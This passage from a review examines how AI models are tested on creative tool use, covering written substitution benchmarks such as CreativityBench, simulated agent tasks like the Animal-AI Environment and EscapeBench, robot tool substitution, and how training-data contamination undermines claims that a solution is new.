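| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
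| GPT-4o, step by step | 86.0% | – | 83.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | 81.0% | – | 59.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 32.3% | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, step by step | 55.0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 52.3% | – | – |

With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o's score on the four-option problems did not differ significantly from people's. Increasing the number of options to nine lowered GPT-4o's score about as much as people's. GPT-4o still scored 71 per cent on the nine-option problems, and luck explains very little of that, since guessing would succeed only 11 per cent of the time.

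Both companies' newer models did much better than their older ones, and the written answers suggest why. GPT-3.5 chose the swimming cap in only 10 per cent of its step-by-step answers. One of those answers included the objection that a swimming cap is for keeping water out, not holding it in. This mentioned the relevant property, since a material that keeps water out can also keep water in, but didn't apply it to the new job. GPT-4o suggested turning the cap upside down and chose it every time. For sweeping a floor without a broom, GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, on the grounds that a wig is a hair accessory. GPT-4o compared the wig's strands to bristles and always chose it.

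GPT-3.5's mistakes look like functional fixedness, because its answers kept returning to the object's usual function. But Gjerde and colleagues had no condition that avoided bringing that function to mind, and one would be awkward to create in writing, because the word "wig" already suggests what a wig is for.

Even GPT-4o did very poorly on one item, which asked what to use to cut a cucumber into cubes without a kitchen knife. The options were a ruler, a peeler, a whisk and an ashtray. The expected answer was the ruler, which 80 per cent of people chose. GPT-3.5 also did very poorly, and both models mostly chose the peeler on the grounds that a ruler isn't sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may take physical experience to know that a thin, hard edge can cut something as soft as a cucumber. They may be right, but this is one item out of 20. A peeler does have a blade, and a fifth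 of the people didn't choose the ruler either.

Some of these new problems had familiar solutions. In one, the substitute for a hammer is a saucepan, which Nair, Gizzi and Sinapov (2024) had already used in place of a hammer in their own test in *Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models*. Other solutions are close to everyday practice, such as taking a cake out of the oven with a folded beach towel. Writing new problems therefore protects only partly against contamination, the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data.

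### Pictures of the objects

About two-thirds of the people in Gjerde and colleagues' first experiment said they had solved the problems by picturing them, but presenting the problems with pictures made no significant difference to people's scores or GPT-4o's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 75 to 47 per cent. The problems and answers were the same, so the model probably had trouble getting information out of the pictures or combining it with the text. A model can therefore score poorly on a visual test of an ability that it shows in words.

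Nair and colleagues separated these two things better by including a condition in which the ordinary tool was present. They tested several small models that handle both images and text, including four versions of CLIP, a program that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Each model saw pictures of four objects and had to pick the one that could serve as a scoop, hammer, spatula, toothpick or pair of pliers. When the tool itself was among the four, every CLIP version got at least 92 per cent right, LLaVA got 98 per cent, and ViLT, the weakest model, got 68 per cent.

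The models did poorly when they had to find a substitute, such as a bowl for the scoop or a safety pin for the toothpick. They could evidently recognise tools in pictures, so failure to recognise objects was not the main reason. Accuracy generally improved when Nair and colleagues also described the features the object needed, but describing the task mostly reduced it. CLIP matches pictures to phrases and doesn't work through a problem, so a description of the right shape may just have given it a better phrase to match. The improvement therefore only loosely resembles that of the children who could make a hook once they knew that the job called for one. The researchers also chose the correct substitutes themselves, one for each tool.

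### Problems with no list of answers

Tian, Ravichander and colleagues' *MacGyver* (2023) was the first large collection of problems that a model has to answer in its own words. GPT-4 wrote the 1,683 problems, making each one harder by ruling out an easy solution and then adding objects that didn't help. People checked the problems and judged 1,306 of them solvable, and 82 per cent of those required using an object unconventionally, such as rolling out dough with a wine bottle.

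The remaining 377 problems can't be solved with the objects provided. They serve as a control that multiple-choice tests lack, because a model that proposes a solution to every problem will get all of these wrong. On a sample of 323 problems, a single answer from a person was correct 65 per cent of the time, while most of the 2023 models were correct 35 to 42 per cent of the time. GPT-4 did better than most models, and on average it found workable solutions slightly more often than people did. It scored lower than people overall because it rarely recognised that a problem couldn't be solved and often proposed a solution anyway.

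Open-ended answers bring a written test closer to real invention, but someone has to judge them. Tian and colleagues paid people to grade each solution for feasibility, which is slow and expensive.

### From an object to what its parts can do

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) made *CreativityBench*, a much larger test that a computer can score. Its 14,280 problems are set in eight places around a home, such as the kitchen, garage and garden. They also wanted to find out whether a model that chooses the right object can identify which part of it is needed for the task.

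They first had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, write a database of objects. The model divided each object e into a set of parts P(e), described each part p by its attributes A(p), and worked out from those attributes a set of affordances F(p), the things the part could be used for. Attributes include temporary states as well as fixed properties, because an object's uses can change over time. For instance, an empty vacuum-cleaner bag can store things, while a full one can serve as a cushion.

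The instructions to GPT-5.2 contain an example about reading glasses, whose parts are the front frame, lenses, hinges, arms and tips. A lens is made of glass, rigid and fragile. Its ordinary affordance is to focus light for someone who is reading. But if someone breaks it, the sharp edge can cut things. The database records each affordance as an action with three conditions:

- The use condition is what someone must do to the tool beforehand. Here they must break the lens.
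- The environment condition is what the surroundings must provide. Cutting needs nothing special, but focusing sunlight would need the sun.
- The recipient condition describes what the tool can act on. The broken lens needs something thin and fairly soft, such as tape or paper.

Every part gets six affordances. One is its normal function, and the other five are "emergency" uses graded from 1 (a rare last resort) to 5 (something people would readily do). Cutting with a broken lens gets a 2 because it is dangerous and ruins the glasses.

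The database contains 157,427 affordances for 3,816 objects, but these objects are variants of only about 400. Qian and colleagues sampled 50 objects for each of the eight places and then generated versions of them in different materials and conditions.

### Working backwards from a solution

The process creates each problem by starting with an affordance from the database and working back to a situation that calls for it. If the affordance is cutting with a broken lens, GPT-5.2 has to invent someone who needs it without mentioning lenses or cutting. This might be a person who has a parcel sealed with tape and no scissors. The instructions warn against revealing the mechanism. For example, if the affordance is wetting a surface, GPT-5.2 should write about a stain on a jacket, not about someone who wants to make a damp spot.

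The next step checks the answer against the other parts of the same object. If an arm of the glasses would puncture the tape just as well and leave the lenses whole, the process discards the lens and starts again with another affordance. If the lens passes, a language model compares it with every part of other objects that might go in the scene, based on ease of access, safety, the damage it would cause, how willing people would be to use it and how common that use is. A key would be a more sensible way to open the parcel, so it can't appear in the scene. From the objects that remain, the process picks 3, 6, 9 or 12 distractors, including some that could do a similar job less well and others that couldn't do it at all.

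The model taking the test reads the problem and a description of every object, including the attributes of each part but not the affordances. It must name an object and a part and explain how to use them. Under the looser of two scoring rules, "glasses" is enough, while under the stricter one the model must also name the lens, so "glasses, hinge" fails. Any other object fails under both rules, even if it would open the parcel.

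As the parcel example shows, the "right" object is whichever looks best after the better ones have been removed, and for the lowest emergency grades it may still be a bad idea. At the other end of the scale, some answers involve no repurposing. Solutions can come from six levels, one of which is a part's normal function, and Qian and colleagues describe the set as roughly balanced across levels. About a sixth of the problems therefore seem to call for a part to do what it was made to do.

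### Right object, wrong part

Ten models chose the right object 51 per cent of the time on average, and both the right object and the right part 19 per cent of the time. Both results are well above chance, which is about 14 per cent for the object and about 2 per cent for the object and part together. But when the models chose the right object, they still picked the wrong part in nearly two-thirds of cases.

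The last two columns of the table show how feasible another language model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, rated the model's proposed action, from 1 to 5. The ratings are separate for fully right answers and answers that named the wrong object.

| Who answered | Right object | Right object and part | Feasibility of right answers | Feasibility with the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% | 4.39 | 4.30 |
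| GPT-5 Mini | 48.6% | 16.9% | 4.26 | 4.46 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% | 3.26 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% | 3.67 | 3.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9% | 15.3% | 3.98 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% | 3.23 | 2.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 24.8% | 3.41 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 18.8% | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 21.5% | 3.48 | 2.16 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.6% | 20.9% | 3.18 | 2.33 |
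| People (100 problems) | 45.0% | 14.6% | – | – |

Ten people with a background in science or engineering tried 100 of Qian and colleagues' problems and did worse than the average model on both measures. This makes it hard to accept Qian and colleagues' conclusion that creative tool use remains a major challenge for current models. They attribute the human scores to the effort of keeping track of so many written descriptions, which seems likely. If so, the test also measures how well someone copes with long lists, and a score of 19 per cent doesn't show a shortfall from human ability.

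The scores also describe ten models that are no longer current. The newest is GPT-5.2, which its developer has since replaced.

### Is the answer key right?

GPT-5.2 wrote these problems and their answers, but it chose the official answer only 18 per cent of the time when it took the test. This may be partly because writing a puzzle around a solution is easier than finding the solution afterwards. With the whole scene in view, GPT-5.2 may also have often chosen something else that would work.

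The feasibility ratings point towards that second explanation. When GPT-5.2 named the wrong object, its proposals were rated 4.30 for feasibility, almost the same as the 4.39 for its right answers. GPT-5 Mini's wrong answers were rated higher than its right ones. For the five models from OpenAI and Google, the average was 3.91 with the right object and 3.87 with the wrong one. For the other five models, it fell from 3.26 to 2.29, so their wrong answers seem to have been real mistakes much more often. The ratings come from a language model, which may overrate fluent explanations, but Qian and colleagues regard them as comparable between right and wrong answers.

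This also bears on one of the paper's more surprising findings, that the Qwen models were better than GPT-5.2 at discovering unusual uses but worse at explaining them. Qwen3-32B matched the answer key more often than GPT-5.2, but if many of GPT-5.2's answers that didn't match were workable, the key is a poor measure of which model discovers more.

Qian and colleagues say they used a single correct answer per problem to keep measurement clear, and don't claim that real problems have only one solution. To check whether the wrong answers were any good, they had a language model compare each one with the official answer. It rated the official answer as strongly preferable in more than 95 per cent of cases. But they first gave the model a justification for preferring the official answer. The lowest mark it could give was for an answer that was "somewhat reasonable" but clearly worse, so an answer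 that would have solved the problem could easily get that mark.

A further analysis used a model to sort the wrong answers by what was wrong with them. Most were classed as physically unsuitable, and few as workable but inferior. This sorting was also biased from the start, because the model was given only a sentence explaining why the answer had been judged unreasonable. The result is hard to reconcile with the high feasibility ratings for GPT-5.2's wrong answers.

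Human checks provide some independent support. The people who tried the 100 problems then read the official answers and gave them an average rating of 3.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness, which suggests that the answer key is reasonable but a fair number of items are debatable. Qian and colleagues also report that 98 per cent of a sample of the generated data passed human inspection, but the sample was 0.1 per cent of the output, which would be about 14 finished problems.

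A better check would be to give people the full scene and several proposed answers, without saying which is official, and ask which answers would work. The test could then accept every answer that most of these people approved.

### Rare uses, crowded scenes and hidden descriptions

Doubts about the answer key matter less for comparisons within the test, because the same key applies to every item. Qian and colleagues grouped similar affordances into clusters. In the clearest comparison, the models did worst when the solution came from a small cluster, meaning that few other objects in the database offered a similar affordance. The models also did worse on emergency uses graded 1 or 2 than on those graded 3 to 5.

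This is expected if models rely partly on uses seen in text, where common uses appear more often. The grades are harder to interpret than the clusters because a low grade means the use is awkward or damaging as well as rare, so a model that rejects breaking a pair of glasses may be making a sensible choice. Rarity affected people's scores less, but those scores were low throughout and came from only 100 problems.

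Adding distractors lowered the models' scores, as it did in Gjerde and colleagues' nine-option condition. The problems were easier when the distractors could do something similar to the solution, perhaps because several objects with sharp edges suggest that the job calls for a sharp edge. In the compass problem, by contrast, the lures included a ruler, which people use in the same settings as a compass but for different functions, so it draws attention away from the useful property. A substitution test should therefore be harder when its distractors are objects that go with the missing tool but don't share the solution's function.

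Step-by-step prompting helped much less here than it had helped GPT-4o. In a test on a tenth of the problems, GPT-5.2 scored 14.2 per cent with the ordinary prompt and 14.0 per cent with the step-by-step one, although Llama-3-70B and Ministral gained 3 or 4 percentage points. The ordinary prompt already asked models to reason before answering, so the test compared two kinds of reasoning. GPT-4o's largest gain was measured against answers given without written reasoning.

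The biggest drop came when models had to request the descriptions one object at a time, instead of getting them all at once, and could answer at any point.

| Model | All descriptions given | Descriptions on request | Average turns taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 8.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.9% | 7.0% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.4% | 8.8% | 2.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 19.3% | 6.4% | 5.4 |
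| Llama-3-70B | 19.5% | 4.7% | 7.9 |

Qian and colleagues blame poor exploration, with models settling on an early guess and not looking further. That fits GPT-5.2, which had looked at the right object in only 8 per cent of the cases where it named a wrong one. But Llama-3-70B had one of the lowest scores even though it took about eight turns per problem and had looked at the right object in 68 per cent of such cases. It may instead have had trouble comparing descriptions spread over a long exchange.

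In 70 per cent of its fully correct answers, GPT-5.2 had never requested the description of the object it chose, so it must have relied on the object's name and what it already knew about such objects. Even when a model did request a description, it only read a paragraph and never tried its idea out, so it had no chance to find that the tape wouldn't tear and choose something else.

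## Agents that must act in simulated and physical worlds

A written test, even the interactive version of Qian and colleagues' CreativityBench, ends once the model has named a tool. An agent that has to act must also find the object, move it into the right place and notice if the plan isn't working. It can fail at any of these steps even after choosing the right tool, which makes its failures harder to interpret. But a test that requires action also shows whether an agent can explore and recover from mistakes, as the orangutans in the hook task did when they kept reshaping their wires.

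Recent tests with pictures show that a model can choose a suitable tool but fail at an early step towards using it, such as locating it. In *ToolDex* (2026), a collection of human demonstrations of creative tool use, the best models named a suitable tool 80 per cent of the time. The test was lenient because a model could name several tools and only one had to match the demonstrator's. The models also had to draw a box around the tool in the picture. GPT-6-Astra did this accurately, but Gemini and Qwen models often named a good tool and then put the box in the wrong place. In *Beyond APIs*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models had trouble spotting the tools in realistic scenes and did much worse at planning which tools to use and in what order.

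### Laboratory tasks in a video game

The Animal-AI Environment (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) is a three-dimensional video game in which software agents can take the kinds of tests that psychologists give to animals. The agent is one unit across and can move forwards and backwards and turn in a fenced arena 40 units square. Coloured balls stand in for food. A yellow ball adds points, a green ball adds points and ends the task, and a red ball takes points away and ends it. Red patches of floor also end the task, while orange patches drain points at twice the normal rate.

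The score depends on speed as well as success. If a task allows t time steps, the agent loses 1/t of a point at each step. An agent that collects balls worth R points in n steps and avoids the coloured floor finishes with R − n/t. Each task has a pass mark, so an agent that finds the solution but carries it out slowly can still fail.

The game has 300 tasks in ten levels, and each task comes in three slightly different versions, making 900 in all. The early levels test whether an agent can reach food, choose the better of two rewards, get around obstacles and avoid dangerous floor. In Level 5, some rewards sit on a ledge or post, and the agent has to knock them down by pushing a block. Levels 6 and 7 repeat earlier tasks with altered scenery or the lights going out. Level 8 tests memory for hidden objects, and Level 9 tests counting. The tool-use tasks are in Level 10.

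Since the agent has no hands, the designers had to adapt the laboratory tasks. Two of the Level 10 tasks come from experiments in which an animal pulls in food with a hook or string. In the game, the green ball lies in a deadly red zone, and the agent has to drag it out by pushing a large movable block that serves as the hook. Because the agent can't pull, it must either turn its back on the ball and push the handle, or reverse into the handle while watching the ball.

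### Children and competition agents

The game's designers held a competition in 2019. They gave developers the arena and its objects but kept the test tasks secret. Most entries were deep reinforcement learning agents, neural networks that learn from reward. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compares some of these agents with children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tasks, four from each level. The children played at home after watching a two-minute video and playing some practice rounds. They had twice as long as the agents for each task. Fifty-nine children finished all 40 tasks. The researchers analysed 52 of these children and 30 agents, leaving out children and agents that did badly on the simplest level.

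On average, the children earned 61 per cent of the available points and the agents 34 per cent. The agents kept up with the children only on Levels 1 and 2. The competition winner solved one simple maze but failed another that differed only in where the agent and the ball started, so it had probably not learned a general way of getting round obstacles.

Some children reached the average pass mark for Level 10, but the average child and all of the agents did not. The two best agents did about as well as the average child on the hook tasks, but worse on two tasks that required pushing blocks to reach a reward.

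The children's low scores probably don't mean they lacked the idea of using one object to fetch another. The researchers point out that human infants can solve a real string-pulling task at about 42 weeks. In the game, the hook was too big for the player to see the whole scene at once, and the ball didn't come steadily closer as it does on a string. Pushing a handle away to bring a ball out may also be harder than pulling a string. The children's results were more closely related to how often they played video games with a joystick than to their age, which suggests skill at the controls mattered a good deal.

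Nobody had trained the agents on the test tasks, but an agent that solved one may not have found the solution itself. It could have practised something very similar with the same blocks, and nobody outside its team would know, because the developers kept their training methods private.

### Language models at the controls

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At each turn, the model received a picture from the agent's viewpoint and replied with a short script of commands to move a number of steps, turn a number of degrees, or write out its reasoning. It received no new pictures while the script ran, and it had at most 30 scripts per task. Each model tried every task three times.

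The models passed some tasks in Levels 1 and 2 but few in later levels. On Level 10, their success rate was very low, about the same as that of the ten best competition agents. The children did better on average at every level, although some did no better than the models on Level 10.

The instructions told the models that grey blocks are heavy but will move if the agent runs into them. The models still had to discover that a block could drag a ball out of danger. In a second experiment, the models also saw an example of successful play, which included pushing aside a stack of boxes. The example made little difference, but the researchers tested it only on the first three levels, so the tool-use tasks had no demonstration control.

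All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. There seems to be no published rerun with models from 2025 or 2026, so these scores don't show how a current model would do on Level 10.

### Steering or finding the solution

The 2024 models often failed at basic steering. They would line up almost exactly with a ball, narrowly miss it, and use more scripts to turn round and try again. A model that turned 180 degrees in one go could fail to see a ball directly to its right. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of controlling the agent may have outweighed the reasoning the tasks were meant to test. A failure on Level 10 could mean that the model never thought of using the block, or that it pushed the block at the wrong angle.

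The models' written thoughts could help to distinguish a failure to find the solution from a failure to carry it out. If a model writes that it will push the handle to drag the ball out, and then misses the handle, it has found the solution but failed to steer correctly. A missing plan is harder to interpret, because a model might act on an idea it never wrote down. A demonstration control would be a better check.

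Another approach is to test a model's decisions without requiring it to steer. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026) does this with 307 tasks in simulated indoor and outdoor scenes. The model decides what to do, and the software works out the path and moves the agent. The best of 12 models, Gemini-4-Argon, completed 67 per cent of the tasks.

Models do much worse when they also have to choose the movements. In *WorldLeague*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) tested 13 AI systems on 60 simulated robot tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, achieved 13 of the 60 goals (22 per cent). The two sets of tasks are different, and neither was designed to test tool innovation, so the gap between 22 and 67 per cent doesn't measure how much choosing the movements lowers performance. Measuring that effect would require running the same tool-use tasks with both kinds of control.

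Poor steering may not be the only reason a model fails to turn a good description into a successful action. *DeepPHY* (2025) tested models in interactive physics puzzles and reports that they could describe physical events but struggled to use that knowledge to predict and control what happened. A model with perfect steering could still push a block without foreseeing where the ball would go.

### Rewarding an agent until it uses a tool

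In the trap-tube task, an animal uses a stick to push food out of a transparent tube with a trap in the middle. Pushing the wrong way drops the food into the trap. Researchers then turn the tube upside down so that the trap no longer works. Most of the chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and New Caledonian crows that had learned the task kept avoiding the harmless trap, as if they had learned to avoid it without understanding why. But human adults sometimes avoid it too, so this behavior is only weak evidence that an animal doesn't understand traps.

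In *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, Wenke, Saunders and colleagues (2019) turned the task into a simple computer game on a 12-by-12 grid. The agent could move in four directions and grab a tool next to it. Nobody showed it what the tool was for, and its only reward was one point for reaching the food within 50 steps.

Agents that learned from this reward alone failed to solve the task in all five training runs. Wenke and colleagues then added a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for encountering things it can't yet predict. With the bonus, agents solved the task in all five runs, after an average of about 102,000 attempts. The first success in each run was a discovery, although the agent may have stumbled on it. By the end of training, the agent had practised with reward for far longer than the carrion crows that learned to use a stick, and its behaviour was learned tool use.

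The agents also failed every version of the task in which Wenke and colleagues changed the layout, the colours or which object acted as the tool. The researchers then trained new agents on a mixture of all these changes, but these agents still solved only 2 per cent of the problems with a new layout and none of those with new colours.

The agents did better, succeeding 40 per cent of the time, when the tool had swapped places and appearance with another object. Although the agent then had to use something that looked like part of the tube, the swap could also make the problem easier. In the example Wenke and colleagues illustrate, the movable object forms one end of the tube, so the agent can move it aside and walk up to the food instead of pushing it. The success rate was at least 24 per cent on every set of problems that included swaps and at most 2 per cent on every set that did not. The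 agents may therefore have learned to clear a path more often than they learned to use a tool.

### Imagining an action before trying it

People need far fewer attempts. In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) designed the Virtual Tools game to study how they manage this. The player sees a two-dimensional scene with a red object and a green goal area, chooses one of three oddly shaped tools and places it in the scene. Objects then move under simulated gravity. The tool might knock the red object into the goal, prop up a platform or tip over a container. If the attempt fails, the player resets the scene and tries again.

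The game requires almost no steering, because the player's only action is to put one object in one place. The tools are unfamiliar shapes with no usual function, like the invented sticks that Defeyter and German gave to children, so the game tests tool innovation with little influence from functional fixedness.

Ninety-four adults each played 14 levels, and could give up on a level after two minutes. On average, they solved 81 per cent of the levels and took 4.5 attempts per level. More than two-thirds of them failed to solve the hardest level.

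Failed attempts show how people reached a solution. On one level, a player first tried to use a tool as a bridge, apparently expecting the ball to roll across. When the ball stayed put, the player realised it needed a push, and after several more attempts found a way to hook the tool round a ledge and launch the ball. The last few attempts were small adjustments. A large change of approach suggests a new idea, while small changes in position suggest that the player is refining how to carry out an idea they already have. A score of "solved" or "not solved" would not capture this difference.

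Allen and colleagues wrote a program that plays in a similar way. It starts with placements above or below the movable objects, since a tool placed elsewhere is unlikely to affect anything. It runs four slightly inaccurate simulations of each placement and scores it as 1 − d/d₀, where d is the closest the red object comes to the goal, averaged over the simulations, and d₀ is the closest it would come with no tool. The score is 0 if the tool makes no difference and 1 if the object reaches the goal in every simulation. The program tries a placement for real once the score is high enough. If it has simulated several without finding a good one, it tries the best so far. It uses the results of both simulated and real attempts to choose which placements to simulate next.

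The program needed 4.2 attempts per level on average, close to the human figure, and mostly had difficulty with the same levels as people. It did better than people on one level because it quickly found that a tool placed under a container could tip it over. Most people tried the harder approach of knocking the container over from above. A deep reinforcement learning agent trained on 4,500 other levels did barely better than chance on the test levels.

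The program found its solutions by searching, without being given the answer to any level. But Allen and colleagues had supplied it with a working model of the game's physics, which the reinforcement learning agent lacked. The comparison shows how useful it is to be able to imagine the result of an action, but not how an agent could acquire that ability. Enough experience can largely make up for lacking it. Allen and colleagues mention agents that learned to use tools in a game of hide-and-seek, but only after thousands of years of simulated experience.

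### Escape rooms made of text

Text-only games let a language model act without having to steer. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 36 such games, in which an agent must escape from a set of rooms. The agent can move between rooms, click on things, type in codes, apply a tool to an object or combine two tools. Many solutions involve repurposing. For example, soap loosens a rusty zip, and chalk ground with a pestle reveals a fingerprint on a mirror.

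An agent that makes no progress for 50 actions in a row gets a hint. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, needed 9.0 hints and 690 actions per game, while the average person needed 4.3 hints and 258 actions. The model got 29 per cent of the way through a game before its first hint, compared with 60 per cent for people.

That last measure is harsh, because one difficult puzzle early on can lower the score for the whole game. Claude needed hints for only 22 per cent of the key steps, compared with 12 per cent for people. It did not necessarily complete the rest by reasoning, since it had plenty of time to try things at random. The easiest versions of the games also reveal a lot about the solutions. A leather belt, for example, is described as good for transmission, and the solution is to fit it to a set of gears. Qian, Han and colleagues also adapted existing online games, so a model may have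 read about some of the solutions.

The models made other mistakes besides failing to think of a use for a tool. Some repeated an action that had just failed. Gemini 1.5 Pro clicked once on a safe with a card slot and then walked away, although it was carrying the right card. To help with such mistakes, the researchers added two routines. One records unsolved problems and the actions that have failed on each. The other prompts the model to suggest uses for its tools whenever it picks up a new one or discovers a new problem.

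| GPT-4o, medium-difficulty games | Hints | Actions | Progress before first hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra routine | 9.8 | 707 | 20% |
| List of problems and failures | 6.8 | 570 | 37% |
| Prompts to suggest tool uses | 7.2 | 594 | 49% |
| Both | 5.0 | 452 | 45% |

Keeping track of failures reduced the number of hints about as much as prompting for ideas did. At least for this model, then, much of the apparent lack of creativity was poor record-keeping. The standard agent had access to only its last ten actions, so it had no record of what it had tried earlier. The prompts for tool uses helped more with getting started, but they also changed what the test measured, because the model still had to find the particular use but no longer had to start looking for one unprompted.

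These are also 2024 models, and newer ones with longer memories might not need the extra routines.

### Robots that test a substitute in simulation

A physical robot has limits that a written problem can easily leave out, such as how much it can lift. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes these limits into account when choosing a substitute tool. The method starts with a robot that can already do a job with one tool, such as using a toy hockey stick to pull a puck within reach.

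The first step is to find which properties of the hockey stick matter. GPT-5.2 generates a list of candidates from a picture of the stick, such as shaft length and blade angle. Software then makes altered copies of the stick, changing one property at a time, and a simulated robot tries the job with each copy. A property matters if changing it affects whether the robot succeeds, for example if the robot fails with a shorter shaft. Further simulations vary the important properties together to find the range of values that work.

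The robot can now assess an object it has never used by scanning it with a depth camera and adjusting its model of the hockey stick until the shapes match. This gives estimates of measurements such as the object's length and angle. If these fall within the working range, the robot grips the object at the point that corresponds to the handle and tries the task.

Akbulut and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, a robot arm had to pull in the puck with an object such as a walking cane or selfie stick. In the second, it had to scoop up sweets without its usual wooden spoon. In the third, a four-legged robot had to find something to stand on to reach a shelf. The table gives the percentage of suitable tools that each method identified when allowed as many guesses as there were suitable tools.

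| Method | Pulling | Scooping | Reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tests of altered tools | 90% | 40% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 choosing from a picture | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated tests with full models of every object | 100% | 50% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 scored low even though it can suggest which properties matter. One reason is that a picture doesn't show everything that matters for a particular robot. Image-based methods tended to rank crowbars highly for pulling. A person could pull in a puck with a crowbar, but crowbars were too heavy for this robot's arm, so they lacked that affordance for the robot. GPT-5.2 did no better when the researchers also gave it the objects' exact shapes, which suggests that it needed a way to test its choices.

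People had given the robot the skill of pulling with a hockey stick, and GPT-5.2 had suggested what to look for. The robot itself found which other objects would work by testing altered sticks in simulation. Not every success was repurposing, however. The objects for the reaching task included a stepping stool, and those for scooping included a metal serving spoon. A robot that stands on a stool instead of its usual box has found a substitute, but it is using the stool for its intended purpose.

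## Showing that a solution is new to a model

The researchers who hand-reared four New Caledonian crows knew which of the birds had watched a person use a twig. Nobody has such a record for a language model, because it is trained on far more text than any person could read and its developer usually keeps the training data secret. The hook task, its solution and its results all appear in published papers, so a model that proposes bending the pipe cleaner may be drawing on one of them. Its training data may also include an account of someone fishing keys out of a drain with a coat hanger.

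A model can also pick up test material after its release. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on invented languages, and ChatGPT seemed to recall parts of the project weeks after a pilot, including fragments of a rule. The researchers thought ruling this out would require a local and perhaps custom-made model, which was not feasible because they needed models near the frontier.

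Defeyter and German could ask a child what a stick was for, but asking a model about its prior knowledge is less reliable. For *FlashAdventure* (2025), a set of adventure games, researchers questioned two models about particular situations in the games. GPT-4o's answers to 3 of 10 questions showed prior knowledge or invention. In one case it had specific knowledge of a game but didn't take the corresponding action when it played. So a model may have learned a solution without using it, and a wrong answer doesn't prove that the training data lacked the right one.

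### Discoveries that were already in print

Mathematicians have learned how easily a recalled or unknowingly rediscovered result can pass for a new one. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems across his papers, and an online index listed 685 of them as open in October 2025. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the model found published solutions to ten problems that nobody had marked as solved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of several Erdős problems GPT-5.2 Pro proved in January 2026 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study that addressed 13 problems from the index. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature.

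An AI system solved Erdős Problem 728 by itself, and a forum member with a good record of finding earlier solutions found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) concedes that nobody can prove no earlier solution exists. A failed search by a skilled searcher is still good evidence, and it would be unreasonable to withhold credit indefinitely. But mathematicians publish and index their results, whereas household tricks turn up in forum posts and video captions, where an earlier example is much harder to find.

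### Problems newer than the training data

One control is to write test items after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to work out scientific laws from measurements. They took 20 laws from the history of science and 24 from papers whose journal version and first preprint both appeared after the models' reported cutoffs. With four observations per task, GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact law in 67 per cent of runs on the historical laws and 21 per cent of runs on the recent ones.

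Recall could explain some of that gap, but the recent laws may also be harder. Testing the model without any observations measures its prior knowledge more directly. In that condition, GPT-6 Astra's predictions scored 0.64 out of 1 on the historical laws and 0.32 on the recent ones. The second score suggests that general knowledge of physics gives a model a head start even on a law it hasn't read. Using a law published after the training cutoff therefore keeps the published answer out of the training data but leaves in much of the knowledge that helps a model guess it. Zhao and colleagues add that they had to trust the cutoffs that developers reported.

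A new problem can also have a known solution. In the First Proof project, eleven mathematicians contributed unpublished research problems. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that AI systems did better on problems that resembled published results, and in several cases adapted an earlier proof line by line, keeping its notation without citing it. Tool tests have the same weakness, since some of the new substitution problems that Gjerde and colleagues wrote have well-known solutions.

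### Searching what a model has read

A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can search it for test items directly. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of one such model, Olmo 3. They covered all of the data from its later training stages and a 1 per cent sample of the earlier text. Besides exact copies, they looked for "semantic duplicates", passages that are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model to solve it.

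Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. Developers usually filter out test items by looking for matching strings of text. None of the standard filters the researchers tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of these duplicates.

They then trained three models on data that included reworded versions of half the problems in a reasoning test, at about the rate they had estimated for real training data. Compared with clean training, this raised scores on the other half by 10 to 11 percentage points. Contamination can therefore raise a model's scores even on items with no duplicate in its training data, so writing new items in the format of an old test doesn't fully protect against it.

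For a tool test, searching for "pipe cleaner" would miss the story about the coat hanger. A search by meaning could find it, but would show only that the idea was in the training data, not that the model used it. Finding nothing is weak evidence that a solution is new when the search covers a small sample of the data. The method also works only for models with open training data, and the version of Olmo 3 in this study is small.

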